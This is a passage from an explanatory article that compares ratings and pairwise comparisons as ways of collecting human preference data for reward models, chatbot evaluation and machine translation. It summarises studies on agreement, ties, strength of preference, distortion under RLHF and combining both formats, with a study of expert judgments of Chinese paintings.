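The accuracy of comparisons also depends on which items annotators compare. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out the effect for several patterns of pairings. Suppose a developer wants to rank 20 language models and can test only 19 pairings. If the developer compares the first model with the second, the second with the third and so on, the estimated gap between the first and the last contains the errors of all 19 pairings. If the developer instead compares one model with each of the other 19, the estimated gap between any two of those 19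 contains the errors of only two pairings.

In an experiment on Mechanical Turk with circles, ages and distances, comparing every item with every other gave the most accurate estimates, and comparing each item only with the next in a chain gave the least accurate. Comparing every item with the same one works well only if the others don't all beat it nearly every time.

The pattern matters less for reward models, whose training pairs mostly stand alone, than for any test that ranks language models. A poor choice of pairs can make comparisons look worse than they are.

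### An early test on chatbot answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) studied this question using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model that is now long out of date. People and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rated answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison.

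They report that the two formats disagreed in about 60% of cases. Their tables give 59.4% for people and 58% for GPT-3.5, while their introduction has the two figures the other way round. These totals count a tie in one format and a winner in the other as a disagreement. Separating the ties changes the picture:

| | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
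| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

People's ratings and comparisons had opposite winners in only about one pair in seven, and GPT-3.5's in one in eleven. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer 66% of the time for people and 62% for GPT-3.5.

People's ratings tied more often than their comparisons did (40.8% against 30.9%). Most ratings were above 4 and many were 7, so answers of different quality often got the same score, which is the ceiling effect again. A scale with more room at the top would have removed some of the disagreement.

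It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the format. People disagree with each other, and with themselves, when the format stays the same. To measure agreement between annotators, Bansal and colleagues gave half a point when only one of two judgments was a tie. Applying the same rule across formats gives

40.6% + 45.0% / 2 = 63.1%

One person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time. So changing the format seems to have lowered agreement about as much as changing the annotator. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because a majority's answers vary less than a single person's. Both are low, since random answers with the same share of ties would agree about 56% of the time. A better test would have had the same people give ratings twice and comparisons twice, to see how much their answers changed within each format.

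The researchers found that the answers in inconsistent pairs were closer in quality, as one would expect if many of the inconsistencies came from noise. They also suggest that people value different qualities in each format, but their evidence conflicts on which qualities. According to the abstract, people favored dense answers when rating and accurate ones when comparing. But in one of the paper's examples, annotators preferred an answer for its density when comparing and penalized the same density when rating.

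### Training on one format and testing on the other

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then judged these picks against answers from an older OpenAI model, once with comparisons and once with ratings. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

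| How people judged the picks | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparisons | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| By ratings | 5 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that evaluation in each format favors models trained on that format, but the results support this only for comparisons. With 553 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the one-point lead under ratings means very little. The lead of almost six points under comparisons is about twice its standard error. A cautious reading is that training on comparisons helped, but the ratings had too many ties to show the improvement.

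The training data also differed in quality. GPT-3.5 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed. This removed many position errors from the comparisons, but the ratings had no similar check. The comparisons cost $600 and the ratings $150, so the result doesn't show which format gives a better reward model for the same money.

### Reward models from the same annotators

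Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference first rated two answers to a prompt on five-point scales, then compared the same two answers. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of judgment, starting from the same language model. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is right if it scores the better answer higher.

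| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings of helpfulness and four other qualities | 92.4 |
| Plain comparisons | 91.5 |
| Graded comparisons, strength used as a required gap | 91.5 |
| Graded comparisons, strength used as a weight | 92.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best one trained on comparisons differ by 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the judgments, including how strong each preference is. Training on the ratings first and then on the weighted comparisons raised the score to 93.7.

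The differences are larger within individual categories than in the overall scores. Models trained on plain comparisons scored higher than those trained on helpfulness ratings on mathematics and code (97.9 against 95.8) but lower on safety (90.5 against 94.6). The models trained on comparisons also had fewer pairs to learn from, because the team dropped the roughly three in ten pairs on which annotators disagreed or had no clear preference.

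RewardBench tests comparisons, yet training on ratings did no worse on it than training on comparisons, so evaluation does not always favor training in the same format. This is probably because annotators saw both answers when they rated them. Any tendency to score high or low canceled out within the pair, and annotators could judge each answer against the other.

Rating first probably also influenced the comparison. An annotator who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 3 is unlikely to choose the second. The correlation between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the strength of preference was 0.90. Some of this agreement presumably comes from annotators wanting to be consistent, so the two datasets may be more alike than if separate groups had produced them.

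The comparisons still added detail. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Reward models trained on comparisons derived from the ratings also did worse than models trained on real comparisons.

### Twenty years of translation scores

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have changed formats several times. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, trace the changes at WMT, the field's main annual evaluation:

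- In 2006, judges rated how fluent and how faithful each translation was on five-point scales.
- From 2007, judges ranked five translations at a time, because rankings were more consistent.
- In 2016, WMT adopted direct scores from 0 to 100, which are reliable when each item has at least 15 judgments.
- In 2021, WMT introduced a method in which experts mark each error and its severity. Direct scores had begun to place good human translations below machine output.

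WMT replaced ratings with rankings because judges were inconsistent, and later replaced rankings with scores, but neither format solved the problem for good. When translations became good enough that only experts could see their errors, WMT changed who judged them and what the judges looked for.

Song and colleagues then tested whether seeing two translations together improves the current method. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or simply said which of two was better on a five-step scale with a tie in the middle. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

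| | Errors, one translation | Errors, side by side | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Annotators agreed most when they saw both translations and marked the errors. When they only chose the better translation, they agreed barely more than when they marked errors in one translation at a time. Song and colleagues suggest that choosing a winner forces annotators to weigh accuracy against style, and different annotators may weigh these differently.

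The side-by-side view had a clearer effect on how consistently annotators marked the two translations. When both translations from Chinese contained the same error, annotators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw them separately and 68% if they saw them together. For English to German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Missing a shared error in one translation makes the other look worse, which is why separate marking produced so few ties.

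Seeing the pair together doesn't explain all of this improvement, because consistency also rose by about half as much between translations that annotators had not seen together. The researchers think that working side by side sharpened the annotators' standards. Experience could also explain the rise. The annotators marked single translations in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

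All three methods ranked the translation systems almost identically. The only reversal, between two English-to-German systems, was not statistically significant. Simple comparisons found significant differences in eight of the ten pairs of systems, while each way of marking errors found them in six of the ten. The researchers estimate that simple comparisons cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations. This saving doesn't show that comparing is faster than rating, because marking errors is slow and a single rating without it would also be cheaper.

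*Contrastive ESA* (2026) changes only how many translations annotators see at once. In the standard method, they mark errors in one translation and then score it. When they saw three together, the average time per translation fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and agreement between annotators rose. Part of the time saved probably comes from reading the original text once instead of three times. People rating chatbot answers could save time in the same way if the prompt is long, but they would save less if most of the reading is in the answers.

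### When the judge is a model

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models judge whether an answer reads as if a native speaker had written it. Their dataset has 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, with human scores from 1 to 5. Eight models scored a held-out part of the data, either one answer at a time or both answers in a pair together. In both cases, the researchers worked out the winner, or a tie, from the scores rather than asking the models which answer was better.

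Averaged over the eight models, the result matched the human result for 41.5% of pairs when the models scored answers one at a time and for 56.8% when they scored them together. Agreement rose for all eight models, and the scores themselves also came closer to the human scores. Detailed scoring criteria helped models more when they saw one answer than when they saw two, which suggests that seeing a second answer provides some of the same help as written criteria.

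People may not benefit as much from seeing both answers together. The human annotators had scored the answers that way, so models that saw both were scoring under the same conditions. If a mediocre answer looked better to people beside a poor one, only a model that saw the poor one could reproduce that effect. The models' single scores might have matched the human scores better if people had also seen each answer alone.

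Human annotators can also use earlier answers they remember as a standard, but a model that scores one answer per request has no others to compare it with. This lack of examples does not fully explain the result, though, because when the researchers added three answers with their scores to the request, the models' average match with the human winner rose only to 41.7%.

The result need not conflict with *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, which found that model judges were easier to distract in comparisons. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested planted distractions, whereas Whitehouse and colleagues used answers as the models wrote them. Seeing both answers can help a judge with ordinary pairs and still make the judge easier to fool with planted distractions.

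### Time, ties, raters and the final measure

The tests agree most clearly that showing answers together helps. Translators marked errors or gave scores more consistently when they saw several translations together, and ratings made with both answers in view trained a reward model as good as one trained on graded comparisons. There is little evidence that choosing a winner works better than scoring when raters see both answers. Comparisons do have an advantage over ratings of single answers in some tasks, but four other differences make its size uncertain.

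Rating five answers to a prompt takes five judgments, while comparing every pair takes ten. If each answer takes 90 seconds to read, reading all five to rate them takes seven and a half minutes. Reading for the comparisons takes 30 minutes if a different annotator judges each pair, because each annotator has to read both answers. None of the tests on chatbot answers gave the two formats equal annotator time, so we can't tell from them which format is better for a fixed budget.

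Bansal and colleagues allowed ties, as did Song and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues did not. Suppose that 30% of pairs are equally good and every annotator recognizes them. If the form allows ties, two annotators agree on all of these pairs. If they must choose, they agree by chance on only half, and overall agreement falls by 15 percentage points although their judgment is just as good. Agreement figures from forms with and without a tie option are therefore not comparable.

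Averaging three people's whole-number ratings gives scores in steps of a third, which breaks many ties. A project that pays for only one rating per answer doesn't get this benefit. In most of these tests, the same people also judged all the items being compared, so the tendency of some people to rate consistently higher or lower than others did less harm than it would if each answer went to a different person.

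Which format looks better can depend on the final measure. On Mechanical Turk, comparisons looked better when the researchers scored the order of the items than when they scored the distances between them. In the Alpaca experiment, the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared when people evaluated the answers with ratings. A fairer test would use an outcome that depends on neither ratings nor comparisons, such as whether a program runs correctly or an answer contains factual errors. For writing and advice, where no such outcome exists, researchers can evaluate the trained models in both formats and report both results.

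## What comparisons leave out: strength of preference and absolute quality

Even if people always picked the better answer, their comparisons would leave out three things a developer may need to know: how much better that answer is, whether either answer is acceptable, and how answers to different prompts compare.

### Three users and two answers

Suppose three users value two answers to the same prompt as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

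| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| User 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| User 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Users 1 and 2 choose A and user 3 chooses B, so A wins by two votes to one. But B has the higher total, because users 1 and 2 lose only 0.1 each if they get B, while user 3 loses 0.8 if she gets A. If user 3 valued B at 0.11, the votes would be the same, but A would have the higher total. The developer could not tell which case is true by collecting more votes from people like these three.

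Inconsistent choices can reveal some of the missing information, because people are more likely to choose the answer they value less when the two answers are close in value. Let β be the users' decisiveness in the Bradley–Terry model.

| β | Users 1 and 2 choose A | User 3 chooses A | A's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 31% | 45% |
| 5 | 62% | 2% | 42% |
| 11 | 75% | 0% | 50% |
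| 20 | 88% | 0% | 59% |

B wins the vote unless β exceeds about 11. At lower values, users 1 and 2 split their votes almost evenly because they prefer A only weakly, while user 3 almost always votes for B. As β rises and people choose more consistently, their votes reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

### How much satisfaction can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how badly training on comparisons can serve users who disagree. Its measure is *distortion*, the highest average value any allowed model could give users divided by the average value the trained model gives them. In the example, training toward A has a distortion of 1.9/1.3, or 1.46.

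Their analysis assumes that each user has her own values between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everyone. It treats one prompt at a time and allows an unlimited number of comparisons, so any loss comes from what the comparisons omit. If each user makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

β/2 × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This minimum is 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5.0 when β is 10.

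A case with a β of 5 shows where it comes from. Suppose one of a hundred possible answers is special. A fifth of users value it at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Against any ordinary answer, the special one wins 99% of the votes in the small group and 38% in the large one, or 50% overall. Each pair of ordinary answers also splits the votes evenly, so nothing in the data identifies the special answer, although its average value is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

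When β is large, standard RLHF has a worst-case distortion at least about twice this minimum, even if training can change the language model without limit. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original one, and the worst case then grows exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three answers in which nearly all comparisons involve one answer that the original model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of the other two answers, and training then favors the wrong one of those two. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion.

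*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the minimum in every setting the paper covers. It searches for a mix of answers that no other allowed mix would beat in a majority of comparisons. But it cannot recover strength of preference when the votes don't contain it. If A and B were the only choices and β were 20, it would also pick A.

These are worst cases, and real users may be far from them. The bounds also don't rule out a method that does better by finding patterns in several choices by the same user, which is another reason to keep a stable code for each annotator. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) covers distortion within groups of users.

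Public chatbot arenas have the same weakness, because they fit the same formula to votes from people with different needs. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model may satisfy users less on average than a lower-ranked one.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Strength of preference matters even when everyone agrees. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always find the best model from comparisons of answers to the same prompt, even when the only preferences considered are the developer's.

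Their proof uses only two models and two prompts. Suppose one model gives the right dose of a medicine and writes a clumsy poem, while the other gives a dangerous dose and writes a good poem. Each model wins one comparison. The developer of a medical assistant and the developer of a poetry app would record the same two results but want different models. An algorithm given only those results must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model.

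The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that this can be misleading. Nearly everyone prefers a correct dose to a dangerous one, and a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one. The model would treat these preferences as equally strong because people agree on them equally often, though the dose matters far more. Most training pairs are also compared only once, so there is no frequency to use.

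Training does make such trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with DPO, the overall loss fell, but it rose on 27% of the validation prompts.

As a remedy, they asked five annotators how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, for more than 25,000 pairs. This is a graded comparison with money as the scale. The annotators reported that it took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. If w is the amount, the training loss is

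loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

In a small experiment, annotators compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred as a whole. Training on the amounts that expressed strength of preference favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain comparisons.

A full training run gave more mixed results. On new pairs, the models trained with and without amounts favored the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When a language model weighted the pairs by importance, the model trained with amounts did slightly better (49% against 46%), but it did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style (56% against 67%). Both models rarely beat GPT-4 on a public benchmark, though the one trained with amounts won more often (5.9% against 3.8%). The evidence supports the idea that amounts shift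 training toward important errors, but the gains are small. The amounts were also hypothetical, since nobody paid.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change which model is best, because every model has to answer that prompt anyway. Only the size of the gaps between scores has to be comparable across prompts. A developer can therefore choose between two models without knowing the absolute quality of their answers, which comparisons don't measure, but she needs to know it to decide whether any answer is good enough to give or whether the chatbot should admit that it doesn't know.

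### Contested pairs look like agreed ones

When annotators disagree about a pair, a reward model should ideally give the two answers similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested whether reward models do this on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, for which they obtained the individual annotators' judgments. In 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

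The researchers trained reward models on the combined judgment for each pair and measured how strongly the models favored one answer. For models trained on comparisons, the table shows the probability they gave the favored answer. For the model trained on ratings, it shows the gap between the two predicted scores on the five-point scale.

| Annotators' judgments | MultiPref, comparisons | HelpSteer2, comparisons | HelpSteer2, ratings |
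|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Mostly called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Disagreed | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The models were about as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones. Each group contains only 69 to 298 pairs, so small differences mean little, but the pattern appears in both datasets. It also appears with ratings, so changing the format does not solve the problem if the model still predicts a single score for each answer.

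Majority labels leave out dissent, but that does not fully explain the result. When Zhang and colleagues trained on every annotator's label in MultiPref, the models became less decisive on all pairs, and the figures for agreed and contested pairs were still almost equal (0.67 and 0.66). A reward model has to predict from the text alone whether people will disagree about an answer, and these models failed to do so.

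Most of the disagreement did not come from carelessness. In a sample the researchers examined by hand, answer length played a part in 38% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 44% of HelpSteer2's, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. A language model trained on such scores learns to write for only one side when people's tastes differ. Language models used as judges also tend to pick a side. One judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref's contested pairs, about the same rate as in pairs where annotators agreed (73%).

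Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a range of opinions. Their best detector used HelpSteer2's ratings to estimate how likely each score from 1 to 5 was, and flagged answers likely to receive both 1s and 5s. Given one contested pair and one uncontested pair, it would identify the contested one about 65% of the time, while a model trained on comparisons did no better than chance. The detector was slightly worse at predicting which answer people preferred (66% against 68%).

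In 2025 Daniel Halpern, Evi Micha and colleagues proposed training a set of reward models so that, for each pair of responses, the share of models scoring a response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. This preserves disagreement but still reflects only how many annotators prefer each response, not how strongly. In the three-user example, two-thirds of the reward models would score A higher, regardless of how strongly user 3 felt.

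### Margins and weights

In graded comparisons, raters report how strongly they prefer one response to the other. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes an earlier generation of Meta's language models, used four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Each level set a margin, the gap that the developers trained the reward model to leave between the two responses' scores.

The margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear winner, and a larger margin helped more. It also pushed the scores toward two extremes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the team removed the margin for the next generation of models because its benefit shrank as the data grew.

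Adding a margin doesn't help user 3 either. Suppose users 1 and 2 call A slightly better, with a margin of 1, and user 3 calls B much better, with a margin of 3. The best-fitting scores put A ahead by log(2/1) = 0.69 without margins and by 1.03 with them. The logarithm in the loss limits each vote's pull on the scores, so a single vote cannot outweigh two opposing votes, however large its margin.

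Multiplying each vote's loss by its strength does reverse the result. A then has a weight of 2 and B a weight of 3, which puts B ahead by log(3/2) = 0.41. A developer who wants strong minority preferences to count should therefore weight individual votes by strength before taking a majority. This works only if "much better" means roughly the same thing to different annotators.

### Response time as a sign of strength

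People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until one leads by a set amount. Evidence accumulates faster when the options differ more in value. In the three-user example with a β of 20, user 3 would decide in about a sixth of the time users 1 and 2 need.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can reveal a population's average preference, even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. Their method worked on simulated data and on a real dataset of choices between payments at different times, where a method using only choices remained biased. They did not test it on chatbot answers.

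The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold for how much evidence they need before deciding. If user 3 decides on little evidence, she will seem to have a strong preference. Differences in reading speed cause a similar problem, because annotators may spend a minute reading two answers and a few seconds deciding.

*ResponseRank* assumes less because it compares response times only within each annotator's work and uses their order instead of their exact lengths. In simulations, it needed 61–83% as much data as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to do equally well. It did poorly on MultiPref's real response times. Those annotators also had to say how strong their preference was and give reasons, which may have hidden the time they took to choose.

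Other signals of strength gave better results with the same method. Using agreement among MultiPref's four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, by 3.0 percentage points. Using the strength that annotators stated raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Agreement helps a model learn which differences are clear, but it cannot capture user 3's strong preference, which counts as disagreement.

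Similarly, ranking response times within one annotator's work can show which of that person's preferences are strongest, but not whether user 3 cares more than user 1.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues found that reward models learned better when annotators compared answers to two different prompts. They argue that two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often nearly equal in quality, so it is hard to tell which is better. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality.

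Their formulas imply that annotators with a decisiveness of 1 choose the better of two answers to the same prompt about 67% of the time when the quality of answers to that prompt has a standard deviation of 1. If average quality also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, annotators choose the better of two answers to different prompts about 73% of the time.

Some of those extra correct choices only show which prompts are easy to answer well. But comparisons across prompts still helped when Sun and colleagues had the reward models pick the best of 500 answers to the same prompt. The benefit was largest when the answers to each prompt were similar, and small when they differed widely.

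The annotators in these experiments were reward models with added noise. Comparing a poem with a medical answer was no harder for them than comparing two poems, since they already had a score for each response. People may find the question of which is better strange, and may interpret it differently from one another. A pilot with human annotators should come before any large effort to collect such comparisons.

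Comparing answers across prompts also does not directly show which error the developer should fix first, even if annotators prefer a correct dose to a good poem. To find out, she could show annotators both pairs of answers and ask which improvement matters more. *ResponseRank* notes that ranking comparisons by strength can, under reasonable assumptions, determine the values of all the items, apart from the zero point and the unit. But the annotator has to read four answers for each judgment.

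### Whether either answer is acceptable

Some forms, such as Chatbot Arena's, let people say that both answers are bad. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss cannot use this response, because it names no winner. A small extension treats "barely acceptable" as a third competitor with a fixed score of 0:

P(A wins) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + 1)

Economists use the same device for shoppers who may decide to buy nothing. It makes the absolute level visible:

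| Scores of A and B | A wins | B wins | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| −1 and −2 | 24% | 9% | 67% |

In both rows A gets about 2.7 times as many votes as B, so the rows would look the same in a plain comparison. The extension assumes that annotators name a winner only if that response is acceptable, so the instructions have to state this. The extension also brings back the offset, because a strict annotator will call more pairs bad than a lenient one will.

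A developer can also do without pairs entirely. *KTO* (2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that trains a language model on single answers labeled good or bad. The name refers to the two psychologists' theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make models more factual, describes how the labels enter the training. Each answer has a reward,

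reward = log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

and training pushes the reward of good answers above a baseline and that of bad answers below it.

*KTO* trains models on single answers labelled good or bad, and in its experiments this did as well as or better than training on comparisons. The method also suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which rarely contain two answers to the same prompt. However, it scores each answer against a baseline that depends on how far the model has moved from the original, so the resulting reward does not measure whether an answer is acceptable.

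In the three-user example, good-or-bad labels can put answer B ahead, depending on where users draw the line. If they call anything above 0.4 good, B gets three good labels and A gets two. If they draw the line at 0.55, B gets one and A still gets two. The labels record only whether each user finds an answer acceptable, so with the line at 0.55, user 3's 0.9 counts the same as a 0.56 would.

### Whether a 9 shows more than a 7

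With ratings, the three users could report their values directly. The main objection is that someone who rates an answer 9 may not like it more than someone who rates it 7. Correcting for offset and stretch makes people's use of the numbers more alike, but nobody can observe the feelings behind the numbers.

According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists came to define utility by people's choices and largely gave up on measuring feelings until interest in measuring them returned in the 1970s.

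Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue against relying on averages. Surveys ask people to choose between categories such as "not too happy" and "very happy", which show the order of their feelings but not the distances between them. In an earlier version of the paper, they prove that one can almost always reverse the ranking of two groups by stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others, without changing the order of any answers. This is possible even if everyone uses the scale in the same way. They examined nine prominent areas of happiness research, and the data did not meet the conditions for a ranking that stays the same however the scale is stretched or compressed.

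The same objection applies to the three-user example. Suppose an answer valued at 0.5 is just short of usable and one valued at 0.6 is just good enough, so the difference between them matters far more than it seems. Replacing 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 with 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 keeps the values in the same order, but A's total is now 1.8 and B's is 1.2.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, agree that numerical ratings of feelings are "made-up" but show that they predict what people do. They followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia over several decades, with about 700,000 observations. The lower people rated their satisfaction with a job, partner or neighborhood, the more likely they were to leave it later. The relationship was nearly linear, so a one-point difference in rating predicted about the same difference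 in the likelihood of leaving at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

This makes extreme stretching of the scale less plausible, but it does not refute Bond and Lang's mathematics, because the chance of leaving might rise unevenly with unhappiness. A straight line for a whole population also does not show that one person's 7 equals another's. In Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, Kaiser suggests next testing whether the relationship differs between men and women or between age groups.

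Ratings can show the strength of a preference only if all the steps on the scale are worth about the same to any one person, and a step is worth about the same from one person to the next. People's starting points can differ. If user 3 adds 0.2 to both of her ratings, both totals rise by 0.2 and B keeps its lead. To settle trade-offs between prompts, the ratings also have to measure how much an answer matters. A poem and a medical answer can both improve from 2 to 5 in quality without being equally important.

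Majority voting also requires an assumption about how much different people care. It gives every preference the same weight, which is a poor assumption in the three-user example. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which prevents a rich annotator from dominating but also removes any real difference in how strongly annotators feel. Either choice is partly a decision about fairness, which the developer cannot settle by collecting more data.

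*A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close a scale comes to having equal steps, rather than whether they are exactly equal. A developer can apply the same idea to differences between people by calculating how wrong the ratings would have to be to change a decision. In the three-user example, user 3's preference for B is 0.8 and the other two users' preferences for A total 0.2. If the steps are equal for each person, B remains the better choice unless user 3 exaggerates more than four times as much as the others.

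For that to happen, User 3 would have to be near the top of the range of stretches that Benjamin and colleagues measured, mostly 0.4 to 1.6, and both other users near the bottom. If she had valued B at 0.4 instead of 0.9, exaggerating by 1.5 times would be enough to reverse the result, and the developer should then treat the two answers as too close to call.

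## Combining ratings and comparisons in one collection

Ratings and comparisons have different weaknesses, so a developer who collects both can use the comparisons to rank the answers and the ratings to place them on a scale.

### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

The most direct test of this idea is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 paintings in both formats (the PPAINT dataset). The paintings were divided into three categories of 50 (flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures), and five specialists judged each category. They first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including brush technique, composition and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the category's 1,225 possible pairs on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

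| | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the experts' rankings (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings from two halves of a panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Sets of a good, a medium and a poor painting in the right order | 92% | 86% |

Kendall's W is 1 if all experts produce the same ranking and close to 0 if their rankings have nothing in common.

The experts used the rating scale very differently. Their mean scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Each expert had studied sample paintings for every level beforehand and could look at them again while rating, so examples alone did not get the experts to use the scale the same way. Some of the spread may reflect real differences between the paintings, because experts in different categories rated different ones.

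The experts also had personal habits when comparing paintings. Some never called a tie, while one did so for about a quarter of the pairs. Every expert chose painting A in more than half of cases, with rates from 52.8% to 70.0%. If the paintings were assigned to sides at random, this indicates a position effect.

The comparisons had an advantage, however, because more judgments make a ranking more stable. Each expert rated a painting once per quality but saw it in about 24 comparisons. In total, the experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours rating.

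To control for the difference in numbers, Zhao and colleagues converted each expert's ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs, so that a 4 and a 3 became a win and two 4s became a tie. They then measured agreement on the verdicts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.373 for the real comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings.

The control shows that averaging over many judgments does not explain the whole gap. But the control doesn't equalize the work, since 50 ratings are enough to produce all 612 converted verdicts. A five-point scale also forces ties that a finer scale would break. In addition, the experts already knew the paintings when they began comparing them.

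The ratings did well for the time they took. One expert spent about seven hours on comparisons, which gave a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's. Three experts spent about an hour and a half in total on ratings, which correlated at 0.910 with the full panel's ranking from ratings. Three experts make up more of a five-person panel than one does, which favors the second correlation, but the difference in time is large.

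### Fixing the scale with a few agreed ratings

Zhao and colleagues combined the two formats in four steps, separately for each quality in each category until the last step:

1. **Choose reference paintings.** They picked up to two paintings at each of levels 2, 3 and 4, preferring those on which the experts' ratings varied least. This gave three to six reference paintings per group.
2. **Let the comparisons set the order.** Every painting started with 1,500 Elo points, and each comparison moved points from the loser to the winner. Between two ordinary paintings with equal points, the winner initially gained 16.
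3. **Pull the reference paintings back.** After each pass through all the pairs, each reference painting moved 15% of the way toward a target set by its rating, with 400 points between neighboring levels. One with a target of 1,900 that had slid to 1,800 would move to 1,815. The program made 150 passes.
4. **Convert points to scores.** With q for a painting's points, the formula is

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(a × q + b)))

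The researchers chose a and b to fit the reference paintings from all groups together. The curve keeps every score between 1 and 5.

As a check, they repeated the procedure with a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, then ran both methods without the reference paintings.

| Agreement between the two methods | With reference paintings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the rankings | 0.995 | 0.999 |
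| Average difference between scores, in points | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Groups with similar score distributions | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

The comparisons produced almost the same order with or without the reference paintings, but without them the scores depended more on the choice of formula. Removing the reference paintings changed the scores by an average of 0.34 points in the Elo version and 0.44 in the Bradley–Terry version.

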